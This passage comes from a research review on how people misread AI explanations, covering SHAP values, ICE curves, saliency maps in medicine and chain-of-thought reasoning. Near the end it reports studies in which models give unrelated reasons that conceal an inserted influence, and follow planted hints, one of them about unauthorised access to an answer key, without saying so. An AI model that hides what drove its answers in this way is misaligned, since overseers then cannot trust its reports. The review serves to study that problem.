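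An earlier study by the same three researchers and two others, *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), tested people on what each explanation stated and what it left unspecified. All the explanations were faithful to the model, so inaccuracies in them could not have caused people's errors. Even explanations that were very easy to understand could easily be misread, because people paid less attention to the limits of explanations that seemed simple. Those who misread the explanations were also overconfident.

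### The errors in numbers

One participant reasoned that because three of Alex's features had contributed negatively, their values were low and Alex needed to increase them. This plausible inference can lead to the opposite of the right advice.

Suppose a model scores applicants on a single feature $x$, and the score is $(x-4)^2$. The comparison population has four people, with $x$ equal to 1, 2, 6 and 7. Their scores are 9, 4, 4 and 9, so the average is

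$$\frac{9+4+4+9}{4} = 6.5$$

An applicant with $x = 3$ scores $(3-4)^2 = 1$. Since $x$ is the only feature, its SHAP value is the whole difference from the average:

$$\phi_x = 1 - 6.5 = -5.5$$

The attribution is correct, but it does not show what would happen if $x$ changed. Because it is negative and the applicant's $x$ is below the population's average of 4, a reader might conclude that the applicant should raise $x$ to 4. That would give the model's lowest possible score, since the score is $(x-4)^2$. Lowering $x$ to 2 would have been better, giving a score of 4.

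A curve of the score against $x$ would have prevented this error, because it visibly falls between 3 and 4. But ranking features by the steepness of their curves causes a different error, because steepness shows how much the score would change if the feature did, not how much the feature contributed to the current score. In the linear credit model, the line for years in the current job is equally steep for everyone, yet an applicant with the average of 6 years gets an attribution of zero.

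Ranking features by a counterfactual explanation fails for a similar reason. Suppose a linear model adds 1 point per unit of feature A and 2 points per unit of feature B. An applicant is 20 units below average on A and 1 unit below average on B, so the attributions are −20 for A and −2 for B. If the applicant needs 4 more points, B would have to rise by 2 units or A by 4, so the smallest change to a single feature is to B. Someone who concludes that B is the main reason for the low score is wrong, because A lowers the score ten times as much as B does, relative to the average.

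### Adding more explanations

Supplying the information people were missing did not always correct these mistakes, and in some cases it strengthened them. Xuan and colleagues next showed their nine participants all three explanations side by side, which together could answer all four questions. Participants often picked the explanation they found most intuitive and kept using it for everything. One participant had ranked the features from the ICE curves, then saw that the SHAP values seemed to agree and took this as a sign that reading rankings from curves was valid. The agreement may have been a coincidence, and it made the mistake harder to notice. Another participant couldn't make sense of the SHAP values and ignored them.

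A chatbot did not reliably fix the problem either. It used a language model to work out what the person wanted to know, then ran a suitable explanation method and showed the result. But it never mentioned that the first explanation could not answer the question. After reading about SHAP values, one participant still thought the features in the counterfactual explanation were the important ones. Another asked why ICE curves couldn't rank features and insisted on using them anyway, because they also showed the effects of changes.

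### Stating the limits

Research on teaching suggests that people give up a misconception more readily when someone tells them that it is wrong, explains why, and offers a better answer. Xuan and colleagues built a second chatbot on this principle. When a user asks a question, the chatbot takes these steps:

1. It works out what the user wants to know.
2. It checks this against a written description of the explanation on the screen, which covers the explanation's purpose, how a program makes it and what nobody can infer from it.
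3. If the explanation can't answer the question, the chatbot says so and gives the reason.
4. It then shows another explanation that can answer the question.

An online trial tested the chatbot with 316 people, most of whom knew little about AI. Half worked with SHAP values and half with ICE curves. Within each half, one group saw only the explanation with a short note on what it showed, one used a version of the chatbot that stopped after the third step, and one used the full chatbot. People in the chatbot groups had to ask at least five questions about each of two sample applicants.

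Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants, without the chatbot. They could answer four of them from the explanation on the screen. For the other six, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation", which was an option on every question. The table gives the percentage of those six questions that people got right.

| Explanation | Explanation only | Chatbot states the limits | Chatbot states the limits and shows a second explanation |
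|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP values | 28.7 | 49.7 | 65.7 |
| ICE curves | 16.4 | 34.3 | 60.6 |

Most of the questions had three or four possible answers, so someone answering at random would have chosen "cannot tell" roughly a quarter to a third of the time. Without help, people with SHAP values did about as well as that, and people with ICE curves did worse. The trial also answers the worry that the interviewees were just being polite, since everyone in it had the option of saying that the explanation was no help.

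The full chatbot raised the scores by 37 percentage points for SHAP values and 44 for ICE curves. Stating the limits without showing a second explanation raised them by only 21 and 18 points. Perhaps people find it easier to accept a chart's limits after seeing another chart that answers their question.

The chatbot taught people which questions each explanation could answer, and not simply to say "cannot tell" more often. Saying it more often regardless of the question would have lowered their scores on the four questions that the explanation could answer, but those scores rose too, from 68 to 80 percent for SHAP values and by 13 points for ICE curves. Saliency maps, by contrast, can make people more doubtful of a classifier whether or not it is right.

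The trial probably overstates the chatbot's benefit, because Xuan and colleagues wrote the common mistakes from the interviews into its descriptions and tested people on the same kinds of mistake. The chatbot groups also spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for the others, so some of the gain may have come from extra time and practice. Nobody tested whether people remembered what they had learned a week later. No group received a second explanation without a statement of the limits, so the evidence that a second explanation alone isn't enough still comes from nine interviews.

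Even with the full chatbot, people gave unsupported answers to more than a third of the questions that their explanation couldn't answer. 77.5 percent of the questions that participants typed into the chatbots were outside the scope of the explanation on the screen, according to a language model's approximate count. With ICE curves, the most common out-of-scope question was which features mattered most.

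People who learned only the limits of the SHAP values rated them as less detailed than did people who saw the same kind of explanation without a chatbot. Developers who want good ratings from users therefore have a reason to leave the limits out. Adding a second explanation removed this difference, which is a practical reason to include both the limits and a second explanation.

### Data scientists and odd results

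Training in machine learning does not protect people from misreading explanations. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000. Some used SHAP, and others used charts of a transparent model that adds up a separate curve for each feature. The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they changed the ages of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average age in the dataset. This imitates a common way of filling in missing values, and it made the model's predictions jump at 38.

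Only four of the 11 remarked on the jump, although Kaur and colleagues counted any sign of confusion or suspicion. One participant said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a statistical test, found the same pattern and concluded that nothing was wrong. But the test used the same faulty data as the model, so it was bound to show the same pattern.

In this case, the charts correctly showed that the model treated 38 as a special age. The participants' mistake was to assume that there must be a good reason for it. Probably none of them already believed that people earn unusually well at 38, so this is not simple projection. They seem to have adjusted their beliefs about income to fit the chart, when they should have asked what was wrong with the data.

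Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the features with the least influence appeared to have the most. Some of these people still found a way to make sense of the charts. One wrote that college education, full-time work, marriage and being white pointed to a high income, which "makes actual sense". Someone who saw the genuine charts approved of the model for predicting that widowed people earn more, reasoning that they are more likely to inherit assets. Both stories came from what the participants believed about money and families rather than from the charts.

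The survey also contains some evidence that people will not rationalise everything, since participants who saw the rearranged charts were less confident that the model was reasonable. However, they were no less confident that the explanations were reasonable, and no less willing to put the model into use. Across the whole survey, about two thirds of participants rated the model as more ready for use than not. Participants with more machine learning experience gave lower ratings.

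Many participants also misunderstood the method. Kaur and colleagues asked them what the score on each chart's axis represented. For charts that explained a single prediction, 5.6 percent described it accurately and more than half did not understand it at all. For the other charts, 1.9 percent described it accurately. Participants often mistook the scores for the model's predictions. That mistake leaves people with little except their prior beliefs about income to interpret the charts, so they may rely on those beliefs more.

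*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes another way to explain away odd results. When stakeholders questioned some counterintuitive feature importances, a data scientist reminded them that models don't approach data as people do and use "a lot of complex math". This is the opposite of belief projection, because it treats the model as too different from people to be judged by human standards, but it ends the inquiry just as effectively. No explanation could count against the model if sensible results are taken to show that it works and strange ones to show that it has found a pattern people missed.

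### What the eye adds

Some misreadings have little to do with what the reader believes. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested about the simplest explanation possible, a sentence with each word shaded red according to its importance. They told participants that the shading explained how a model had judged whether a review was positive or negative. They then asked them to rate how important a particular word had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7, which participants could do by looking at the colour.

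In fact there was no model. Schuff and colleagues had assigned the shades at random, so a word's colour had no connection with its length or meaning. If participants rated longer words higher than shorter ones in the same shade, the difference had to come from the participants.

Fifty people each rated 150 words in English. Colour had by far the largest effect, so people were mostly reading the explanation as intended. But several irrelevant factors also changed their ratings:

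- Ratings rose with the length of the word up to about eight letters, and then fell. A longer word has a larger coloured area, which may explain the rise.
- Words in short sentences got higher ratings than words in long ones.
- Ratings crept up over the course of the experiment.
- Strongly positive and strongly negative words got higher ratings than neutral ones.

The effect of positive and negative words looks like it reflects participants' beliefs about the subject. They seem to have rated words partly by how important they themselves would find them. Their comments support this. One person understood that the shading marked a full stop as important but still gave it a 3, because there seemed to be no reason why a full stop should matter. A model can rely on punctuation, and a reviewer who reads maps this way would tend to miss it.

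The effect of word length held up best. It appeared again when 25 German speakers rated sentences for a supposed fact-checking model, and again when 60 people rated English sentences shaded by Integrated Gradients from a real model. The effect of positive and negative words did not reappear in the experiment with the real model, so the evidence for it is weaker. (The German experiment did not test it.)

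Errors of perception may be the easiest to fix. When Schuff and colleagues replaced the shading with a bar chart above the sentence, the effect of word length disappeared, because every word then had the same space for its bar. They also adjusted the colours to cancel the errors their statistical model predicted. This removed the upward drift in ratings over time but created a new distortion related to word length. Neither method corrected most of the other effects. Schuff and colleagues suspect that the effects of belief differ more from person to person, so a correction would have to adapt to each reader.

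### Telling the errors apart

In most of these studies, a wrong answer could have several causes. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, tried to separate these causes by designing the wrong answers in advance. They gave 119 people who worked with machine learning five multiple-choice questions about the income data and a model trained on it. Some wrong options matched whatever stood out most on the chart, some matched common beliefs about income, and some matched neither.

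One question showed a chart of each feature's influence on a prediction of a person's income and asked what the model had predicted. The correct answer was a high income, because the positive influences added up to more than the negative ones. Another option, designed to match the chart, was a low income because the intercept (the model's starting value before it considers any features) had a large negative influence. A third, designed to match common beliefs, was a low income because the person had never married.

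People who had an explanation tool answered 41 to 44 percent of the questions correctly, depending on the tool. People without one, who had to write their own code or find other ways to inspect the model, got 59 percent right. When people with tools chose a plausible wrong answer, they mainly chose the one that stood out on the chart, and only sometimes the one that matched a common belief.

This suggests that beliefs about the subject were not the main problem for these readers, at least with charts of named features. But the researchers wrote the options, so the result depends on how tempting they made each one. The design also can't separate perception from beliefs about the method, because someone who chose the answer about the intercept may have noticed only the longest bar or may have believed that it decides the prediction.

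Haste also played a part. People with tools took between 3 and 5 minutes on average to answer the questions, while people without them took about 20. Kaur and colleagues think that a clear chart encourages people to settle for the first answer that seems good enough. They had expected people to be more careful with interactive tools, which let users change an input and see how the prediction changes. Jacovi and colleagues had proposed interactive explanations in the similar hope that readers would discover their own mistakes. But in this experiment, people with interactive tools found the task harder than people with static charts, spent no more time on it and were no more accurate.

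## Do explanations help reviewers notice that a model is wrong or biased?

A doctor who misreads a heat map can still treat the patient correctly if the model's diagnosis is right. Misreading does more harm when the model is wrong, because an explanation is supposed to help people notice the error.

### Clinicians and deliberately biased models

In a 2023 randomized study in the medical journal JAMA, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether heat maps help clinicians notice that a model is biased. According to a report in The Hospitalist, they recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether the patients had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

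Clinicians diagnosed the first two cases without AI and got 73 percent of the diagnoses right. In the next six, they also saw a model's predictions, some from a reasonably accurate model and others from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. Of the clinicians, 226 saw a heat map with each prediction, and the other 231 saw only the prediction.

The biases were crude. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia, with heat maps that highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the researchers expected people to notice that the model was behaving incorrectly and stop relying on it.

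The table shows how far clinicians' accuracy moved from the 73 percent baseline, in percentage points.

| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased models, clinicians' accuracy fell by 11.3 points to about 62 percent without heat maps, and to about 64 percent with them. The 2.2-point difference was not statistically significant. Without maps, accuracy fell mainly because clinicians diagnosed conditions that patients did not have, and adding maps did little to prevent this.

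Heat maps did worse here than the gap-filling argument would lead us to expect. Even critics such as Grote accept that maps can reveal when a model relies on the wrong part of an image. These maps did reveal that, but clinicians kept relying on the predictions. Belief projection doesn't explain this well, since a doctor who diagnoses pneumonia from the lungs has no reason to expect a map to highlight the bones. Perhaps clinicians barely looked at the maps, did not understand them, or assumed that the model had detected something real that they could not see. We can't tell which from the accuracy figures.

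Radiologists might have done better, because the participants were clinicians who make treatment decisions, not specialists in reading images. The participants were also younger than average and took part through a web survey, where mistakes harmed nobody.

Heat maps may add little to reviewers' accuracy even when the model is good. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 percent without help, 87.7 percent with a model's predictions, and 88.5 percent with both the predictions and SmoothGrad heat maps. The last increase was not statistically significant.

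Explanations often change how much clinicians trust a model. In *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust*, Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) reviewed ten studies. Explanations raised trust in five, had no significant effect in three, and could raise or lower it in the other two. More trust is an improvement only if the model is trustworthy, and Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that too much trust in wrong advice can make clinicians less accurate.

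A hospital could instead hide predictions that are likely to be wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. On decisions where the model tended to be wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62 percent of the time without AI, but only 50 percent of the time when they saw its predictions. Another group saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of those predictions. This restored part of the lost accuracy, but clinicians who saw the message left a condition untreated more often than clinicians working without AI.

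Before the cases with AI began, these clinicians had to confirm that the message did not reveal whether the model had predicted the condition. Perhaps some still took it as a sign that the patient was fine. If so, people can read their own meaning into a missing prediction, just as they can into a heat map. A real system would probably do worse than this one, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide.

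### Guessing what the mistake was

In the JAMA study, clinicians had to notice for themselves that something was wrong. In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, Shen and Huang (2020) instead told online workers that an image classifier had mislabelled a photograph. They showed the workers the photograph with its correct label and asked them to pick the classifier's wrong answer from five options, the other four of which were random. Some workers also saw five saliency maps from three different methods.

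People guessed less accurately with the maps. In the first experiment, they were right 73 percent of the time with maps and 81 percent without. The two groups had seen different photographs, so Shen and Huang ran a second experiment in which both groups saw the same 200 photographs and no worker was in both groups. The table shows the percentage of correct guesses by the likely cause of the classifier's mistake.

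| Likely cause | Photographs | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier used only part of the object | 44 | 52 | 57 |
| Classifier picked another object in the picture | 20 | 71 | 74 |
| Two things look alike | 112 | 84 | 66 |
| Classifier relied on the background | 18 | 59 | 41 |
| All photographs, including 6 with a doubtful "correct" label | 200 | 73 | 63 |

The small gains in the first two rows were not statistically significant, but the losses in the next two were. People without maps probably did well on look-alikes because only one option resembled the object in the photograph. Projection helps here because the classifier made a mistake that a person might make. The maps may have distracted people from the resemblance.

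The result for backgrounds is harder to explain. In one example, the classifier labelled a photograph of a bathroom with no curtain as "shower curtain". A map that highlights the rest of the bathroom should make that mistake easier to guess. There were only 18 such photographs, but the first experiment found a similar loss on a different set.

These results seem to conflict with those of Yang and colleagues, whose maps helped people predict a classifier's mistakes, but their participants did not know when the classifier was wrong, so a map could help just by making them more doubtful. Extra doubt was no use to Shen and Huang's participants, who already knew the classifier was wrong and needed the maps to show which things it had confused. On average, the maps didn't show this. Shen and Huang suggest that the methods may work poorly on images the classifier gets wrong, and that showing five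 maps together may have made each less useful.

### Faults that nobody suspects

Suppose an engineer is checking a model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. The model relies on a tag that one hospital puts on its images, but the engineer doesn't know this. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations would reveal this kind of fault.

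They trained models on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, after adding a misleading cue to every training image of one class. The cue was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To test whether a model relied on the cue, they added it to images the model had put in other classes. If more than 85 percent of these images then moved to the cue's class, they counted the model as faulty. They counted a model as normal if fewer than 10 percent moved for any cue.

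Saliency maps tended to mark a tag in an image when the model was faulty, but they often marked it for normal models too. An engineer who sees a highlighted tag therefore has a reason to investigate, but can't conclude that the model uses it. The methods were poor at revealing the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

An engineer who doesn't suspect the tag may examine only images without one, and no map can highlight a tag that isn't there. To simulate this, Adebayo and colleagues compared maps from faulty and normal models on untagged images. They conclude that the maps would not alert the engineer to the tag. Their similarity scores are less clear-cut, because with three of the four saliency methods the two models' maps were only weakly similar. But an engineer would have no normal model to compare with, and a difference between two maps would not reveal its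 cause.

They also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some of them knew that the classifier might rely on misleading cues. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
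|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

TCAV measures how much a user-chosen concept, such as "stripes", affects a model's predictions. Only people who had both TCAV and a warning rejected the faulty model. A warning without an explanation did not lower the rating.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works for people who haven't been warned. That seems slightly harsh. SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered these people's median rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3 and left the normal model's at 4, so some of them must have noticed something. But a rating of 3 is neutral, and a hospital needs its engineer to reject a faulty model. TCAV also depends on someone choosing the right concept to test, so it works best for faults that people already suspect.

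*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) scores explanation methods differently and reaches a more optimistic conclusion, arguing that some of them may be able to detect misleading cues nobody knew about. Even if that is right, a method's score doesn't show that an engineer looking at its output would notice the cue.

### Accepting explanations that agree with you

An explanation that conflicts with a reviewer's beliefs could be a sign that the model is wrong. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), in *Expl(AI)ned*, studied whether people learn as readily from such explanations as from ones that match their beliefs. They asked 153 German property experts how much a balcony, the city and the local share of Green voters each raised or lowered an apartment's price per square metre. The experts then estimated prices for other apartments, either without help, with an AI system's predictions, or with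 both predictions and SHAP values. Afterwards, everyone answered the original questions again without help.

Experts who saw SHAP values changed their answers by €299 on average, compared with about €165 for the other groups. The values had about 50 percent more influence when they had the same sign as the expert's original answer. Bauer and colleagues treat a new belief as a weighted average of the old belief and the explanation:

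$$\text{new belief} = (1 - w) \times \text{old belief} + w \times \text{SHAP value}$$

Suppose, with invented weights, that $w$ is 0.3 for an explanation with the same sign as the expert's belief and 0.2 for one with the opposite sign. An expert who thinks a balcony adds €400 and sees a SHAP value of €1,000 revises the estimate to 0.7 × 400 + 0.3 × 1,000 = €580. If the SHAP value is −€200 instead, the expert revises it to 0.8 × 400 + 0.2 × (−200) = €280. Both SHAP values are €600 away from the original belief, but the first changes it by €180 and the second by €120.

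Bauer and colleagues call this confirmation bias, because someone following Bayes' rule would not give evidence more weight just because it agrees with their beliefs. This is debatable, since if you know a subject well and aren't sure how reliable an AI system is, an explanation that contradicts you is also a reason to doubt the system. The experts did not show this asymmetry for beliefs they held with little confidence, which is consistent with both interpretations.

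Their other experiment shows more clearly the harm of accepting explanations that match what people already believe. In it, 607 members of the public decided whether to lend money to strangers. Participants saw ten traits of each borrower and an AI system's prediction of whether the borrower would repay. One group also saw LIME values for each trait. Before they had any help, participants already lent less often to very competitive people, and the LIME values showed that competitiveness counted against a prediction of repayment.

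When the system predicted that one of the most competitive borrowers would repay, people with explanations overruled it 46.5 percent of the time, compared with 21.2 percent for people who saw only the prediction. They made the right decision in these cases 53.5 percent of the time, compared with 78.9 percent for the prediction-only group. The prediction already reflected competitiveness, so people with explanations were in effect counting it twice. Across all borrowers, they made the right decision 57.5 percent of the time, compared with 63.1 percent for people without explanations.

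After the system was gone, people who had seen the explanations still gave competitiveness more weight than before. The LIME values also showed that agreeableness, the trait they had relied on most, hardly mattered. They gave it less weight while they could see the explanations, but then went back to their old view. Both experiments measured beliefs about apartments and borrowers, not about the AI system, but a reviewer who learns in this way will tend to remember the explanations that matched what they already believed.

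### Discriminatory models

Explanations can also persuade people to support a model without revealing anything about how it works. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicts whether law graduates will pass the bar exam. It predicts that every Black man will fail and that everyone else will pass. Because most candidates in the data passed, the model is 93.7 percent accurate, but predicting a pass for everyone would be 94.8 percent accurate.

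They showed the model's predictions for eight candidates to 83 people online. Everyone saw each candidate's profile and some background on the model, such as the fact that computer scientists had developed it at a prestigious university. One group saw nothing else, a second also saw accuracy statistics, and a third saw those statistics plus charts comparing the candidate with others and profiles of similar candidates. All of this information was correct, but none of it revealed the model's rule. For example, the profiles of similar candidates showed their real exam results, which hid the fact that the model would have failed every Black man among them.

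People who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6 percent of the time, compared with 69.5 percent for the other groups. They also trusted it more than people who saw the least did. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, a higher share than in the other groups. Nobody worked out the model's full rule.

The groups were small, and Correll and colleagues deliberately left out feature attributions, which would have ranked race and gender highest. The experiment shows that irrelevant detail can make a bad model more persuasive, but it didn't test whether an informative explanation would have helped reviewers notice the problem.

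Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) tested more informative explanations in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, with better results. In a series of studies, they showed 818 people without machine learning expertise charts explaining models that approve or refuse loans. When the models were biased, people who understood the charts better saw more bias and trusted the models less.

To check that the charts caused this, Kaufman and colleagues varied the design. Charts that displayed information explicitly helped people detect bias more accurately than charts that left them to infer it. The benefit was small but real, at 0.22 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, about 59 percent of people with the clearer chart would do better than the average person with the other one. However, redesigning a chart so that people saw less bias in an unchanged model also raised their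 trust in it, by 0.19 standard deviations. A developer could therefore make a model seem fairer by changing only the chart.

These readers had an advantage over the engineer with the knee X-rays because most people already have some idea of which features a loan model should not use. They only had to find one on the chart. Bias would probably be harder to notice in a model that used postcodes as a stand-in for race.

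### Questioning the AI system

Someone who can talk to an AI system can ask it to defend its answer. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four difficult two-choice questions each, on subjects such as contract law and medicine. Participants answered each question, discussed it with GPT-3.5, and then answered again. They knew that the system was usually right but not always. GPT-3.5 had answered three of each participant's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly.

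Participants were right 71 percent of the time after the discussion, up from 55 percent before it. But they would have scored 75 percent by adopting the system's original answers. When the system's original answer was wrong, the discussion roughly doubled the odds participants assigned to it.

Each participant had one question that the system had got wrong, and 72 of the 192 participants still answered it correctly. In 40 of those cases, the participant had drawn contradictory information out of the system, worked out the answer by questioning it in several ways, or both. In another 20, the system had supported the right answer during the conversation after all.

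Half the participants first read arguments that a language model had written for both answers. They did better than the others when the system's original answer was wrong, but not overall. The arguments also made them less inclined to move towards the system's answer in general, so their better performance on wrong answers may be another case of doubting the system more overall. GPT-3.5 is now very old, and it may be much harder to draw contradictions out of a current system.

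In a second experiment, people checked GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

### How researchers caught the Covid-19 shortcuts

*The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* describes how saliency maps helped DeGrave, Janizek and Lee show that the Covid-19 models relied on text markers and other features outside the lungs. This is evidence in favour of saliency maps, because the models had looked good on accuracy scores alone.

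The maps in the JAMA study also highlighted irrelevant parts of the image, and clinicians relied on those models anyway. A map that conflicts with viewers' expectations is therefore not enough to alert them to the problem. DeGrave and colleagues were investigating the models, whereas the clinicians were trying to diagnose patients. A text marker is also easier to recognise as irrelevant than a patch of bone. In addition to examining the maps, DeGrave and colleagues tested models on X-rays from hospitals that had not supplied the training data, and the models did much worse on them.

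The other experiments suggest that both suspicion and further testing matter. People who were warned rejected the faulty dog classifier only when they also had TCAV, which measured the effect of the concept they had reason to suspect. Many of the people who resisted GPT-3.5's wrong answers did so by asking more questions. But reviewers in these studies weren't randomly assigned to run further tests after seeing the same explanation, so it isn't clear how much of the success came from testing and how much from knowing what to look for.

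Even without heat maps, the poor results at new hospitals would have shown that the Covid-19 models were unreliable, but not why. The maps suggested specific causes, such as the text markers, which researchers could check by changing the markers and rerunning the models.

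## Do people read a model's written reasoning the way the model uses it?

Heat maps are easy to misread. When one highlights the word "Mexican" in a restaurant review, the reader has to guess whether the model detected a country or a type of food. A written explanation can specify which, but the reader still has to assume that the model used each sentence the way its words describe, and that assumption is hard to defend.

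### Reasoning before an answer and justification after it

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes each token from all the text so far. Many models now write a long passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, so the reasoning can influence the answer. A justification that the model writes after answering may be accurate, but it can't have influenced the answer.

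Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of text on three models in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*. They asked for lists that had an expected item, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning, for example that it should avoid Einstein because pseudoscientific groups had co-opted the name. The share of lists containing the expected item fell from over 99 percent to between 7 and 44 percent, depending on the model, so the reasoning did influence the answers.

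Hao and colleagues then asked the models why the item was missing. The three models gave the inserted reason 14, 35 and 71 percent of the time. When the inserted reason was a hatred of humans, they gave it 1, 5 and 18 percent of the time. The rest of the time they gave unrelated reasons, such as wanting a range of fields. The researchers call this concealment, partly because internal activity associated with deception was strong while the models wrote these reasons. But a model that was only producing a plausible reply to "why didn't you mention Einstein?" might write something similar. In both cases, someone who relied on the unrelated reasons would be wrong about why the item was missing.

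### Do models state what influenced them?

Turpin and colleagues (2023) planted misleading cues in prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them. Yanda Chen and others ran a similar test in 2025 with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 percent.

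Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested similar hints on 12 models with public weights and found higher rates of acknowledgement. The written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of the 10,276 cases where it changed the answer, ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 percent across models. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8 percent, nearly double its earlier figure. Young's hints were more explicit, which probably explains some of the difference. The rate also varied by type of hint. It was 79.4 percent for unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5 percent for a claim that the model had given the same answer in an earlier conversation.

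These rates also depend on who reads the reasoning. The 69.7 percent comes from a language model that judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second procedure first searched for telltale words, counted any match as an acknowledgement, and passed only the remaining cases to other language models. It gave 82.6 percent for the same cases. For hints that cited a Stanford professor, the first method gave 53.9 percent and the second 97.3 percent. A model can mention the professor and then argue for the professor's answer on other grounds, and deciding whether that text discloses the influence takes interpretation.

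The final answers users see are less informative than the full reasoning. A second paper, Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), examined cases where a model followed a misleading hint. In 55.4 percent of them, the reasoning contained words related to the hint but the final answer didn't. In another 11.8 percent, neither did. Someone who read only the answers would therefore have missed the hint in about two thirds of these cases.

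According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), faithful reasoning must mention every influence on the answer and correctly describe how the important factors relate to one another in producing it. Hint experiments can't test the second requirement, because they only check whether one known factor is missing.

### The AI narrative test

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentences in a chain of thought affect later ones. They first had to find out which sentences actually did:

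1. They took a chain of thought and chose a later sentence as the target.
2. They deleted one earlier sentence and kept everything else.
3. They had the model write the target sentence again.
4. A language model rated how similar the new sentence was to the original in meaning and in its role in the solution. A very low rating meant that the deleted sentence had influenced the target, and a very high one meant that it hadn't. They left out cases in between.

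In symbols, an earlier sentence $d$ influences the target if

$$\text{next}(R) \neq \text{next}(R \setminus d)$$

where $R$ is the question plus all the reasoning before the target, $R \setminus d$ is the same text without $d$, $\text{next}$ is the sentence that the model writes after it, and $\neq$ means that the two sentences differ in meaning. The model always chose its most likely next token, so random variation could not change the result.

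The chains of thought came from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B solving 15 school arithmetic problems. Each test question marked four earlier sentences, exactly one of which had influenced the target. As a hint, participants saw how the target would begin without that sentence. The participants were 80 native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree, who could earn bonuses for high scores. Each answered the same 50 questions, giving 4,000 responses.

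Participants chose the right sentence 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The best participant got 48 percent. Accuracy did not differ significantly with scientific or technical background, experience with AI, or time spent per question, which averaged 52 seconds.

On half of the questions, at least 50 percent of participants chose the same sentence, so they weren't guessing at random. But that choice was right on only 40 percent of those questions. Individual participants scored 37.8 percent with DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 20.9 percent with Qwen3-32B's, which is slightly worse than guessing. Participants seem to have relied on a common idea of how arithmetic reasoning works, which often led them to the wrong sentence.

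In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to work out the weekly total. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The four options are:

- **A:** a remark that James is doing sprints
- **B:** a restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres
- **C:** "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- **D:** "First, let's understand the components here."

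The correct answer is C, although B looks like the obvious choice because it contains the fact that the target repeats. Without C, the model starts the next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find" and doesn't state the length of a sprint at that point.

### Logic or phrasing?

The sprint example also shows a weakness of the test. Deleting B probably changed nothing because the model could still get the length of a sprint from the question. If two passages carry the same information, deleting either one may have no effect, so neither counts as an influence under the test. A reader who chose B could still be right that the model took the 60 from B.

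The change that C caused may not matter much either, since the total is 3 × 3 × 60 = 540 metres whether the length of a sprint appears now or two sentences later. Levy and colleagues regenerated only the target sentence, so their test doesn't show whether deleting C would have affected the rest of the solution. Both models had solved every problem correctly and may well have reached 540 without C.

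Three of the other questions show how much the meaning of "influence" varies:

| Problem | Target sentence | Most people's choice | Sentence with influence | New target without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of 16 glasses | "Wait, is that right?" | The discounted price is $3 | "Okay, let's see." | "Therefore, the total cost should be..." |
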